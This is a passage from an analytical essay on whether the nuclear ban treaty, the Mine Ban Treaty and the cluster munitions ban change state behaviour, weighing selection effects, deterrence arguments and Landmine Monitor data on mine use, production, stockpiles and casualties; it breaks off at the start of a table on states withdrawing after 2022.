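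The selection argument is strongest against the TPNW. None of the 122 states that voted for it had nuclear weapons, and nearly all had already promised in the NPT not to acquire them. Their compliance with the ban on possession therefore provides almost no evidence that the treaty works. The landmine ban is easier to defend, since France, Britain and some other members had made or used the weapon they gave up.

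Telling selection from a real effect requires an estimate of what each state would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines: the situation when the state signed, and the trend over the preceding years. The treaty probably explains little if an army was already scrapping its mines and continued at the same pace after signing, but it probably explains more if the army sped up or if ministers overruled generals who wanted to keep the mines. Comparing members and non-members with similar enemies and stockpiles would be better still. The most informative cases are members that later acquire a strong reason to use the weapon, since a state that joined only because it was giving up nothing should then be tempted to leave or cheat.

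States that never join a ban may use the weapon less because they fight fewer wars or have bought something better, not because the ban stigmatized it. A decline in their use would be evidence of stigma if it began or sped up after the ban and was steeper than the decline for similar weapons that no treaty prohibits.

Downs and colleagues also argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can hold both to a 5 percent cut. But even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Stronger enforcement made a similar difference with oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged between three and thirty times as much oil as international rules allowed. A new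 agreement then required them to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could turn away or detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect.

None of the three weapons bans sets penalties for a state that breaks it, so on this theory states should comply only where they have little reason to cheat. But the model assumes that each side gains by cheating while the other complies. That fits tariffs and nuclear arsenals better than landmines, because a country that stops mining its own fields gets much of the benefit itself, whatever its neighbors do. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that their argument "fizzles" if the temptation to cheat is less common than game theorists assume.

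Downs and colleagues also think that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. This concession helps supporters of stigma, because campaigners for a ban are trying to change ideas. But Downs and colleagues doubt that anyone knows much about how to do this on purpose.

### Pressure that falls mainly on democracies

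If stigma does work, it will probably work best where people can protest, journalists can ask questions and legislators can refuse funding. Harries, who was managing editor of the journal *Survival*, argues that the TPNW is therefore in practice an attack on the nuclear-armed democracies and their allies, "to the near-exclusive benefit of Russia and China."

Campaigners in NATO countries can press their governments to remove the American nuclear weapons they host, or not to replace the aircraft that would carry them. In Britain, which has a tradition of effective anti-nuclear protest, they can oppose new weapons. No similar movement can press the governments of Russia or China. Harries doubts that Western restraint would encourage restraint in Moscow and Beijing. In the long run, he argues, those governments want nuclear weapons mainly as a response to American conventional strength, which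 a nuclear ban leaves untouched.

Ritchie and Harries (2017) debated this point in *The Real “Problem” With a Ban Treaty?* shortly after the treaty negotiations opened. Nick Ritchie, who researches nuclear disarmament at the University of York, agreed that the pressure would be uneven and would fall first on American allies, but wrote, "then so be it." He sees nothing unfair in a campaign that appeals to the equal moral standing of people and the rule of law, since democracies claim to believe in both. But he added that campaigners have to be consistent and condemn North Korean nuclear tests and Russian nuclear threats as well as NATO's policies.

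Ritchie also denied that Russia and China are immune. China has gradually accepted the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Russia helped create them. He pointed to the slave trade and colonialism, which states long defended before accepting a new norm.

The rules against nuclear proliferation suit Russia and China because the NPT lets them keep their own weapons while forbidding most other countries to have any. Their support for those rules is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a rule that disarmed them. The Atlantic slave trade ended partly because Britain, then the strongest naval power, seized slave ships and pressed other governments into treaties, so it is a precedent for a norm backed by a great power.

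If the TPNW benefits Russia and China as much as Harries argues, it is odd that both publicly oppose it. He suggests that a sensible Russian policymaker would privately welcome the ban movement while scorning it in public. That may be true, but then Russia's public opposition isn't evidence for or against his argument.

Uneven pressure is dangerous if the weapons protect the countries that would give them up. Otherwise, it only limits what campaigners can achieve. Removing American bombs from Europe would make NATO's members less safe if the bombs help to deter Russia. If they add nothing to deterrence, NATO loses nothing by sending them home, even if Russia does nothing in return.

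### Deterrence and the joint statement of July 2017

In a joint statement on 7 July 2017, the United States, Britain and France objected that the nuclear ban treaty "clearly disregards the realities of the international security environment," according to JURIST's *UN adopts historic nuclear disarmament treaty* (2017). They said joining it was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. They also predicted that the "purported ban" would not eliminate a single nuclear weapon, because it did not address the security concerns that they believed made deterrence necessary.

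Critics argue that a government keeps nuclear weapons because it fears a rival. A treaty among other countries leaves that rival as dangerous as before, so the government will disarm only if it can verify that the rival is disarming too. In his rejoinder to Ritchie, Harries complains that the ban's supporters deliberately left this problem for later.

Under Article 4 of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), a nuclear-armed state that joins must disarm by a deadline that the members set, whether or not its rivals have joined. This is stricter than Ritchie suggested when he argued, before the negotiations finished, that the ban would not ask any state to disarm unilaterally. Nuclear-armed rivals could avoid disarming alone by agreeing to join at the same time, and Article 8 allows the members to add protocols on verified elimination, but the treaty gives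 rivals no new incentive to reach such an agreement.

Ritchie also argues that most states have learned to live without nuclear weapons and have found other ways to be secure. Harries replies that some of them could do so because an ally promised to defend them with its nuclear weapons. One could add that most of the rest do not face a nuclear-armed enemy. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what Pakistan or South Korea would risk by relying on conventional forces alone.

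The two men disagree most deeply about whether nuclear weapons are useful at all. Harries doesn't dispute the horror of a nuclear explosion, but points out that this horror is also why governments expect the weapons to deter an attack. Someone who believes in deterrence can accept everything the doctors and physicists reported at the humanitarian conferences and still want to keep the weapons.

A better argument for the ban is that deterrence might fail. The treaty's preamble mentions the danger of a detonation by accident or miscalculation, which deterrence can't reliably prevent. Seventy years of peace is also weaker evidence than the joint statement implies. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent every year, there would still be about an even chance of getting through 70 years without one. Defenders of deterrence can answer that the great powers might have fought another conventional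 war without nuclear weapons, though nobody can test this. But their claim is about risk, and the absence of a nuclear war so far doesn't prove it.

The joint statement also rejected any claim that the TPNW contributes to customary law. In *New Hope for Nuclear Disarmament or “Much Ado About Nothing”?*, Rietiker (2017) argues that this has limited effect, because objectors can't stop a rule from forming for other states. He also thinks that states without nuclear weapons have a special interest in the question, because the weapons threaten their populations. Even if he is right about both points, a rule that exempted every nuclear-armed state would not disarm any of them.

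### Does the TPNW weaken the NPT?

In October 2018 Russia and China joined the three Western powers in the *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UK government. The five states claimed that the TPNW "contradicts, and risks undermining, the NPT." This could mean that the two treaties conflict in law, that the TPNW has weaker inspections, or that it makes cooperation among NPT members harder.

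The legal argument centers on Article 18 of the TPNW, which protects members' obligations under existing agreements only "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty." Rietiker reads this as giving the TPNW priority over any agreement it conflicts with, and he reports that some delegations disliked it for that reason. Lawfare's *Revisiting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* also notes that legal experts think the article subordinates the NPT. Negotiators chose this wording because an earlier draft also protected "rights" under existing treaties, which on one reading would have let the five nuclear-weapon states join the ban and keep their weapons.

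Whether the NPT or the TPNW takes priority matters only if a state can't obey both, and it is hard to find such a case. The TPNW forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, and the NPT forbids most of its members to do so. The NPT allows five states to have nuclear weapons but doesn't require them to, so France could join the TPNW and disarm without violating the NPT. The TPNW's preamble calls the NPT the "cornerstone" of disarmament and nonproliferation and reaffirms that members should implement it fully.

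The American Society of International Law's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* found no support for the objection in basic international law. Arms Control Law's *Friend or Foe* (2018) points out that the TPNW goes further than the NPT in some ways. For instance, it forbids members to supply the five nuclear-weapon states with fissionable material for weapons, which the NPT does not. The treaty's defenders seem to have the stronger legal argument.

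The dispute over inspections is more evenly balanced. In April 2018, American officials called the TPNW "a step backwards on nonproliferation verification", according to Arms Control Law. Under a basic safeguards agreement, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly check the nuclear material a government has declared. The voluntary Additional Protocol gives them more information and wider access, so they can look for undeclared activities. Sweden and Switzerland's failed proposal for stricter safeguards would have added a reference to this protocol, which Brazil did not want to make mandatory.

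Under the compromise in Article 3, each member must at least keep the safeguards it already has. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains in a briefing note that this covers both the basic agreement and the Additional Protocol. A country with only a basic agreement can therefore join without accepting more, while a country that had the Protocol in force when the treaty took effect must keep it. A country with neither must start negotiating a basic agreement within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months.

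The five nuclear-weapon states wrote that the TPNW "fails to meet the highest standards of non-proliferation," and their complaint was reasonable. By 2017 many governments hoped to make the Additional Protocol the normal standard, and the negotiators could have required it but did not. Still, the TPNW is not a step backwards, because the NPT also requires its non-nuclear members to have only the basic safeguards agreement.

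According to Lawfare, the lawyers Newell Highsmith and Mallory Stewart argue in *Survival* that the treaty's rules are discriminatory and would in practice shut out every nuclear-armed state. The treaty does require a state that gives up nuclear weapons to accept safeguards strong enough to give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country. Article 3 sets no such test for states that never had the weapons. One can defend the difference, because a former nuclear-armed state knows how to build a bomb and may have hidden some material. A government willing to destroy its arsenal also seems unlikely to refuse to join because of the inspections.

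Lawfare also reports the criticism that the TPNW does not explain how its "competent international authority" would verify that a nuclear-armed state had disarmed. The criticism is valid, but it also applies to the NPT, which requires members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and has no procedure for checking that anyone has dismantled a warhead.

A new treaty can strain relations between governments even if it is legally compatible with an existing one. The five powers complained that the TPNW was "creating divisions" that could make further disarmament harder, and Harries feared that it would undercut the NPT's authority. Defenders think the new treaty supports the NPT by adding weight to Article VI's promise of disarmament, as *Nuclear norms and the UN ban treaty* argues in The Strategist.

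The ban may have worsened the divisions among NPT members, but it can't have caused them, because they already existed. According to Thakur (2018), members unanimously supported extending the NPT indefinitely in 1995 in return for a package that called for a nuclear test ban and a treaty to end the production of material for bombs. More than twenty years later, the test ban had not entered into force and negotiations on the second treaty had not begun. The 2015 NPT review conference also failed, two years before the TPNW existed. Better evidence of damage would be a government that left the NPT and offered its TPNW membership as a substitute, or one that refused the Additional Protocol because the TPNW doesn't require it.

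### False comfort

A ban can also do harm by diverting governments' effort from a bargain with the major powers. Perkovich (2017) describes skeptics' fear that the nuclear ban would distract from the existing system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Harries lists efforts that might be "starved of diplomatic oxygen", all of which need the nuclear-armed states to take part: the test ban, the treaty on bomb material, and possible new limits on nuclear-armed cruise missiles.

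Negotiating a ban takes up the limited time of diplomats and of the few nuclear weapons specialists in foreign ministries. Success can also make people complacent. A government that has signed a ban may feel it has done its share, and donors and volunteers may move on to another cause, even if all the weapons are still there.

The ban may also make the major powers less willing to bargain. *Responding to the “Ban”*, a speech setting out the American position and reprinted by New Paradigms Forum, claimed that it was hard to imagine an effort better calculated to discredit the disarmament community, because the ban made advocates look unserious about peace and security. Harries worried that the Trump administration would take the treaty as proof that the UN was hostile and frivolous, and would withdraw from other cooperation as well.

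How much this matters depends on how likely the bargain was without the ban. Suppose a ban reduces the danger from nuclear weapons by one unit, and a bargain among the nuclear-armed states would reduce it by ten. The ban does more harm than good only if it lowers the chance of the bargain by more than ten percentage points. It could easily do so if that chance was 40 percent, but if the chance was only 5 percent, the ban would be worth having even if it ruled out the bargain.

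In 2017 a bargain with the nuclear-armed states looked unlikely. The agreements Harries listed had been stalled for years, even with no ban competing for attention. Supporters also hoped the TPNW would make a bargain more likely by bringing those states back to negotiations. The critics' case would be stronger if governments had left serious talks to work on the ban, but they hadn't. Governments didn't leave serious talks for the landmine ban either, because the Conference on Disarmament was deadlocked.

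## Did the landmine and cluster munition bans restrain states that stayed out?

If stigma restrains outsiders, governments that never joined the Mine Ban Treaty should now lay, make, sell and store fewer antipersonnel mines than they did before 1997. Most of the evidence comes from the ICBL, the campaign that won the ban. It has published an annual report, *Landmine Monitor*, since 1999, and now produces it jointly with the Cluster Munition Coalition as ICBL-CMC. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025) draws on public documents, government replies, press reports and social media posts, but its researchers did not enter war zones. ICBL-CMC wants the ban to succeed, which could bias its reports toward good news, but its recent findings are mostly bad.

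Nobody kept comparable records in the mid-1990s, so the earlier figures below are estimates or date from the first years of counting. Most of the latest figures come from Human Rights Watch's summary of the 2026 edition.

| | 1990s | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments laying antipersonnel mines** | About 15 (1999) | Five: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia and Ukraine |
| **Producers** | More than 50 states at some point | 15 non-parties make mines or keep the option; five seem active |
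| **Trade between states** | Open until the early 1990s | None conclusively documented from 1999 until the US transfers to Ukraine in late 2024 |
| **Non-parties' stockpiles** | About 160 million mines (1999 estimate) | Perhaps under 50 million (2025 estimate) |
| **Mines destroyed by members** | Few before 1999 | More than 55 million |
| **People killed or injured each year** | More than 25,000 (estimate) | At least 6,929 (recorded in 2025) |

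### Use, production and trade

The number of governments laying mines fell quickly at first. In 1999 the campaign's researchers found probable use by about 15 governments, and ten years later they could confirm only two, Russia and Myanmar. But wars in Angola, the Horn of Africa and the former Yugoslavia had ended by then, and some of the governments involved had joined the treaty. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the ban restrained states that stayed out.

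India and Pakistan are a better test because neither has joined and they are still rivals. Both mined their border heavily during the 2001–02 crisis. ICBL-CMC lists neither government as a mine user from mid-2024 to October 2025, a period that included another clash between them. But that clash lasted only four days, and India has not given up the weapon. In 2020 it announced plans to make more antipersonnel mines at home, and at the end of 2021 its army reportedly received the first of 700,000 mines of a new type called Nipun.

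Russia shows how little a ban may restrain an outsider that wants the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) describes extensive Russian use of mines in Ukraine since February 2022, with thousands of casualties. It also reports that Russian forces modified commercial drones to scatter mines around Kherson. Some of the mines are new, including the POM-3, a rocket-launched mine with a seismic sensor that detects footsteps. Russian engineers were developing it by 2015, and markings show that some found in Ukraine were made as recently as 2021.

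In 2015 engineers claimed on Russian television that the POM-3 mine could tell soldiers from civilians by their footsteps. The theory of stigma predicts that states outside a ban will offer this kind of justification. Russia had also announced spending on alternatives to antipersonnel mines in 2004, but it still laid mines on a large scale once it was at war.

The other persistent users have different aims. Myanmar's army and many of the groups fighting it lay mines in the country's civil war. North Korea has mined the demilitarized zone since late 2023, and Korean campaigners say it also mines its border with China to stop people from leaving. Governments like these have little to fear from protests at home.

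The record on production is better. ICBL-CMC counts as many as 40 states that once made antipersonnel mines and have stopped. All but four of them (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States) belonged to the treaty in 2025. Another 12 non-parties were still listed as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be making or developing mines. So 12 of the 16 non-parties known to have produced mines had no known active production.

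That is probably more restraint than one would expect if the ban had no influence on outsiders, but large stockpiles may explain part of it. Stored mines last for years, so a country with millions of them can stop production without giving anything up. South Korea's last known production was in 2011, when a company made 4,000 mines, but a new artillery-fired type is due to enter mass production in 2030–31. By November 2026 the list of producers had grown to 15, and Poland, which had left the treaty, was among the five that seemed to be actively producing mines.

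States that stayed out changed their behaviour most on exports. At least nine non-parties, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, formally suspended exports of antipersonnel mines. Iran may be an exception. It claimed to have stopped exporting them in 1997, but deminers in Afghanistan later found hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000, and in August 2025 Iran's defence ministry was still advertising two types for sale.

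ICBL-CMC credits the halt in trade to the campaign and to the stigma created by the treaty. The campaign is the more likely cause, because the United States stopped exporting in October 1992 and the wider trade had mostly stopped by the mid-1990s, before the treaty existed. The treaty probably helped keep the trade from resuming, since each country that joined was one fewer customer for manufacturers in countries that had not.

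Most of the apparent fall in outsiders' mine stockpiles comes from a corrected estimate for China. In 1999 the campaign estimated that outsiders held 160 million mines, 110 million of them in China. In 2014 China told the researchers that it had fewer than five million. That correction accounts for about 105 million of the apparent fall of 110 million. The new figure is also uncertain, because China may have counted containers of scatterable mines rather than the mines inside them.

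Some non-parties, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, have destroyed mines in recent years, but usually while disposing of obsolete ammunition. Russia still has about 26.5 million mines, more than half of the remaining total. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million, which would give it the second-largest known stockpile.

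### What the casualty figures count

The 25,000 casualties a year that Clinton cited in 1997 cannot be compared with the 6,929 of 2025 to measure progress, because the first figure is an estimate of all casualties and the second counts only recorded ones. Recorded casualties fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. They have since risen and fallen with the wars, from 7,093 in 2020 to 4,709 in 2022 and back up to 6,929 in 2025. Of the people recorded in 2025, 1,955 died and 4,930 were injured, according to The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026). The outcome for the other 44 is unknown.

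These totals also include explosives that the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover. ICBL-CMC's breakdown for 2024, when it recorded 6,279 casualties, shows how much this matters:

| Cause in 2024 | Casualties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised mines | 2,077 | 33% |
| Factory-made antipersonnel mines | 1,540 | 25% |
| Unexploded bomblets, shells and other remnants of war | 1,489 | 24% |
| Mines of unspecified type, and unidentified devices | 1,016 | 16% |
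| Antivehicle mines | 157 | 3% |

The treaty bans improvised mines that a person can set off. But armed groups, which lay most of these mines, can't join a treaty between states. In Colombia, which is a member, the government recorded 1,007 incidents of mine use in 2024 and blamed 708 of them on dissidents from the former rebel army FARC. Improvised mines caused 1,530 casualties in 2025, more than any other device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026).

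Unexploded shells and bomblets cause deaths and injuries that even a complete end to mine-laying would not prevent. Children are especially likely to pick them up, and in 2024 they made up three-quarters of the people of known age killed or injured by explosive remnants.

Newly laid mines contributed to the rise in casualties in 2025 but don't explain most of it, although Human Rights Watch begins its summary of the 2026 report by linking the 2025 toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The total rose by 650 between 2024 and 2025. Syria's rose by 587, from 1,015 to 1,602, as Syrians returned to contaminated land after the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, one of the report's authors, called this "a post-war crisis" in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In Myanmar, where both sides were still laying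 mines, recorded casualties fell from 2,029 to 1,891, though they remained the highest in the world.

Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines are a better sign of how much armies are using mines. These casualties rose from 439 in 2020 to 1,540 in 2024, the most since 2011. Mines laid decades ago caused some of them, so the figure doesn't measure new use exactly, but the increase came as armies were laying many more mines in Myanmar and Ukraine.

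Of the 54 countries and areas with recorded casualties in 2025, 39 belonged to the treaty. Heavily mined countries had good reasons to join, and their old mines stayed dangerous afterward, so these casualties don't mean the treaty failed there. The treaty deserves some credit for casualties avoided through clearance, which it requires and donors help fund. Thirty-two members have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Oman in 2025 and Croatia in March 2026. However, clearance by members isn't evidence of whether the ban restrained states that stayed out, such as Russia.

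### American policy from 1992 to 2026

Campaigners had a better chance of influencing the United States than any other state that stayed out, because it has a free press and an active legislature, and most of its allies joined the treaty. It had already suspended exports of antipersonnel mines on 23 October 1992, five years before the ban, and it later extended the moratorium several times. It made its last mines in 1997.

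In 1998 Clinton set a goal of joining the landmine treaty by 2006 if the armed forces could find suitable alternatives. George W. Bush abandoned that goal in 2004. He kept the right to use self-destructing mines anywhere, but ordered the military to stop using long-lived ones after 2010. That order went further than the treaty in one respect, because it also covered antivehicle mines.

Barack Obama's administration announced a review of US landmine policy in November 2009, and campaigners soon visited dozens of American embassies to urge the United States to join the Mine Ban Treaty (Common Dreams, *Time for United States to Join the Mine Ban Treaty*, 2010). The review took almost five years. In 2014 the administration gave up producing and acquiring antipersonnel mines and limited their use to the Korean Peninsula. Donald Trump reversed these limits in January 2020, and Joe Biden restored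 them in June 2022.

Biden kept the exception for Korea that Clinton had defended. By then, South Korea's own forces had taken over the mines on the peninsula, as American campaigners pointed out in a statement carried by Common Dreams (2022). The United States could therefore have joined the mine ban without removing any mines from the demilitarized zone, although joining would have limited how it planned for war there.

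On 20 November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which had requested them despite being a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, and it announced a second delivery on 2 December. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy called the mines "essential" for stopping Russian assaults. FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, says in a brief it has since updated that Biden's policy had clearly banned such transfers. The first announcement came five days before the treaty's members met in Cambodia for a review conference. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern, and campaigners held a silent protest at the meeting, but the deliveries went ahead.

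Trump's second administration lifted Biden's limits on landmine use in late 2025. Nearly four months later, images from southern Iran showed what seemed to be American mines (Common Dreams, 2026). They may have come from the GATOR system, a set of bombs that scatter mines from aircraft. A standard Air Force GATOR bomb holds 72 antivehicle mines and 22 antipersonnel mines. American negotiators had tried to protect mixed systems of this kind at Oslo in 1997.

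The evidence so far is only of antivehicle mines. In its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch refers to images of BLU-91/B antivehicle mines near villages and asks whether American forces dropped antipersonnel mines alongside them. The *Landmine Monitor 2026*, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), concludes only that US forces "may have used antivehicle mines" in or near populated areas in March 2026. The Insider wrongly reported this as signs of antipersonnel mine use. The Mine Ban Treaty doesn't generally prohibit antivehicle mines, even for its members. If the GATOR bombs had their usual contents, they also scattered antipersonnel mines, but nobody has published proof, and the White House has declined to comment.

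### Why the United States stopped laying mines

American forces scattered almost 118,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War, about a quarter of them antipersonnel. For more than three decades afterward they hardly used antipersonnel mines, with one reported instance in Afghanistan in 2002. This may be because the mines were not very useful, though campaigners often treat it as their best evidence that stigma can restrain a great power.

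In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined what American landmines had achieved in the Gulf War. It reported that the armed services had no evidence that the mines had killed or injured enemy soldiers, destroyed equipment or limited the enemy's movements. Some American commanders had been reluctant to use the mines because they worried about the safety and mobility of their own troops, which had nothing to do with a treaty.

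Mines had even less of a role in the wars that followed in Iraq and Afghanistan, where American soldiers spent most of their time patrolling roads and towns and minefields would have got in their way. Bush's policy allowed them to use self-destructing mines for most of those wars, but they still laid no minefields, so their restraint in those years can't be explained by written limits that the government had not adopted.

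The United States stopped using antivehicle mines at about the same time as antipersonnel mines, even though no treaty banned antivehicle mines. This suggests that it had little need for either kind, since if stigma had been the main reason for restraint, the United States should have kept using antivehicle mines. The comparison is imperfect because some systems combined both kinds, so a commander who avoided antipersonnel mines had to give up the antivehicle mines in those systems as well.

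The difficulty of operating with allies probably mattered too. Nearly every other NATO member had joined the treaty, so an American commander who wanted to lay antipersonnel mines in a joint operation would have had to plan around allied troops, bases and aircraft. If the mines had little value anyway, this was a good reason not to bring them.

Stigma is a more convincing explanation than obsolescence for the export moratorium and the limits that Obama and Biden adopted. American mines might have been of little use in Iraq, but foreign buyers still wanted mines in 1992, when the United States stopped selling them. A government that merely had no use for mines could also have left them in storage without announcing a policy, but Obama and Biden both presented their decisions as steps towards joining the treaty.

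But the limits didn't last. American policy changed in 2014, 2020, 2022 and 2025, and two of the four changes loosened it. On Finnemore and Sikkink's account, officials who had internalized the norm would have stopped debating it. In 2024 the administration that had restored the limits made an exception as soon as an ally under attack said it needed mines. One would expect this if stigma mainly prevents uses of little military value.

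The war in Ukraine also makes it harder to argue that mines are obsolete, because both armies lay them and use drones to do it. Tamar Gabelnick, the ICBL's director, has questioned their value there, telling journalists that everything in Ukraine now revolves around drones and asking how mines could protect anyone from those. Mines seem to have been of little use in the wars the United States fought after 1991, but useful again on a long front where infantry attack across open ground.

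### Cluster munitions after 2008

Cluster munitions are a harder test of whether stigma restrains states, because armies never stopped wanting them. One artillery shell can scatter dozens of bomblets over troops or vehicles in the open, while an ordinary shell has to land close to its target to be effective.

American policy again moved towards the ban and then away from it. In 2007 Congress restricted exports of cluster munitions that leave more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. In 2008, a few weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon promised to stop using such weapons by the end of 2018. It said cluster munitions were legitimate weapons with clear military value, but its new standard responded to the same humanitarian complaint that had led to the ban. The Pentagon dropped the promise in November 2017, a year before the deadline, with no adequate replacement ready.

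The United States used cluster munitions widely in Iraq in 2003. Its only known use since then was a cruise missile strike in Yemen in December 2009. This is a better record than Russia's, and obsolescence alone can't explain it, because the Pentagon kept insisting that it needed the weapon. But American forces rarely faced large formations of enemy troops in those years, and they had more precise weapons for most of their targets.

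In July 2023 Biden agreed to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, which had not joined the convention. Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells, and the United States had a large stock of old cluster shells. The Pentagon said no more than 2.35 percent of the bomblets in the shells it chose would fail to explode. Congress had set a lower limit, so Biden used a legal waiver. He had approved at least seven transfers by October 2024.

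The reaction showed that the stigma was real but limited. Biden called the decision difficult, and his officials stressed that Ukraine had promised not to fire the shells in towns and to record where it used them. Britain, Canada, Spain and New Zealand, all members of the convention, distanced themselves from the decision. German journalists later reported that some of the shells came from an American depot in Germany, which was also a member but did not stop the shipments. Members had promised to discourage other states from using the weapon, but they were also helping Ukraine survive and had little wish to obstruct its main supplier.

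Votes in Congress suggest that the stigma against cluster munitions depended on who would use them. In June 2016 the House of Representatives narrowly voted against blocking transfers to Saudi Arabia, which was bombing Yemen, by 216 to 204. In July 2023 it rejected an amendment to stop transfers to Ukraine by 276 to 147. The same humanitarian objection applied both times, but many more legislators thought Ukraine's need outweighed it.

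Other states that stayed out of the ban have often used cluster munitions. Russia fired them in Georgia in August 2008, less than three months after the Dublin conference. Syria's government used them for years from 2012, with Russian help from 2015. Armenia and Azerbaijan used them in 2020, and Russia has fired them extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Ukrainian forces used them too, even before the American deliveries. Campaigners recorded 1,172 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2022, most of them in Ukraine.

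The *Landmine Monitor* attributes 58 casualties in 2024 to cluster munitions, but this figure covers only people hurt by unexploded bomblets after an attack. The campaign counts people hit during attacks in a separate report, so the figure of 58 greatly understates the total harm.

Saudi Arabia is the clearest case of an outsider giving way to pressure. Its coalition denied using cluster munitions in Yemen until researchers found the remains of British-made BL-755 bombs, which Britain had sold to Saudi Arabia decades earlier. Britain asked for an explanation, and its request was hard to ignore because it was one of Saudi Arabia's main arms suppliers as well as a member of the convention. In December 2016, the coalition admitted using the British bombs and said it would stop using them, but it made no such promise about other cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch documented a coalition attack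 with Brazilian-made cluster rockets the following February.

### Manufacturers and investors

Stigma can also work through companies. In August 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced that it would stop making its Sensor Fuzed Weapon. Campaigners had spent years asking banks and pension funds to exclude the company, and many had. The decision seemed to be what they had hoped for, because the United States, which had stayed out of the ban, lost its only domestic supplier while its government still defended the weapon.

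Textron gave other reasons, saying that orders had fallen and that politics had made it difficult to get approval for foreign sales. The Obama administration had suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia that May, after reports that the weapon had harmed civilians in Yemen. This makes export policy the most immediate cause. Stigma still played a part, because the administration and many members of Congress were responding to public criticism of cluster munitions, but it affected Textron mainly through its customers and the officials who approved its sales.

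The timing also suggests that divestment alone was not enough to make Textron stop producing cluster munitions. Norway's state pension fund, one of the largest investors in the world, excluded the company in January 2009, but Textron kept making them for more than seven years. Belgium had banned investment in cluster munitions in 2007, and several other countries followed. These measures probably gave managers another reason to drop the product when sales fell.

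Singapore Technologies Engineering, a company linked to Singapore's government, may have been more sensitive to investors. Norway's fund had excluded it in 2002 for making antipersonnel mines. In November 2015 the company said it no longer designed, made or sold them, and it also left the cluster munitions business. Singapore had joined neither treaty. ICBL-CMC still lists the country as a potential mine producer, because a company's decision doesn't bind its government.

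In South Korea, divestment pushed cluster munitions out of one company without ending their production. Hanwha, a large conglomerate, made both cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines, and some European investors excluded it from their portfolios while it was building up a solar power business. In 2020 it spun off its cluster munitions work into a new company, Korea Defense Industry, which made Hanwha easier for investors to own. At an exhibition in October 2024, the new company displayed an artillery-delivered antipersonnel mine, and it advertises shells that scatter such mines over an area.

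### Comparing members with similar outsiders

Few researchers have statistically compared members of these two treaties with similar countries that stayed out. Such comparisons are difficult because only a handful of governments lay mines in any year, which leaves little variation to study, and because the countries with the most dangerous neighbors tended not to join.

The most relevant quantitative work is about armed groups, which are also outside the treaties. At least 70 of them have promised since 1997 to stop using antipersonnel mines, according to ICBL-CMC, and 48 did so by signing a pledge run by the Swiss organization Geneva Call. *International Conventions and Nonstate Actors* (Gleditsch, Hug, Schubiger and colleagues, 2018) combines a game-theoretic model with data on such groups and their governments, and finds that the two sides' decisions to commit depend on each other. This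 interdependence fits a civil war better than a model in which each side responds to the norm alone. But the groups that signed may already have been ready to give up mines, and the result doesn't apply directly to a state such as Russia.

The production figures allow a crude comparison between treaty members and non-parties. By 2025, all 36 members that had once made antipersonnel mines had officially stopped, while only four of the 16 non-parties with a history of production (25 percent) had formally done so. Counting every non-party with no known active production raises that share to 75 percent and removes most of the difference.

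Neither comparison can separate the treaty's effect from the selection effect. The smaller difference could mean that the ban restrained outsiders as well as members, or equally that most armies in both groups had lost interest in making mines and that a new threat would revive that interest in either group.

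## Do members keep to a ban when they feel threatened?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave several members of the Mine Ban Treaty a strong reason to want antipersonnel mines again. Their response is better evidence of whether members keep to the ban under threat than years of compliance when they felt safe. Five members on NATO's eastern border withdrew, the first ever to do so. The treaty did not allow Ukraine to withdraw during a war, so Ukraine declared the treaty suspended.

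### Who left, and why

Lithuania had already left another ban, the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025, making Lithuania the first state to leave that convention. Lithuanian ministers argued that Russia was firing cluster munitions in Ukraine and that a small country expecting the same enemy should not rule them out. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Finland had never joined the convention. Even so, Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, told parliament on 7 March that Poland was considering leaving it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*.

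On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and in April Finland's prime minister announced that Finland intended to leave too. The notice dates below are from Human Rights Watch (2025), and the exit dates are from MAG, a demining charity.

| | Joined | Gave notice | Exit took effect | Steps and plans since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
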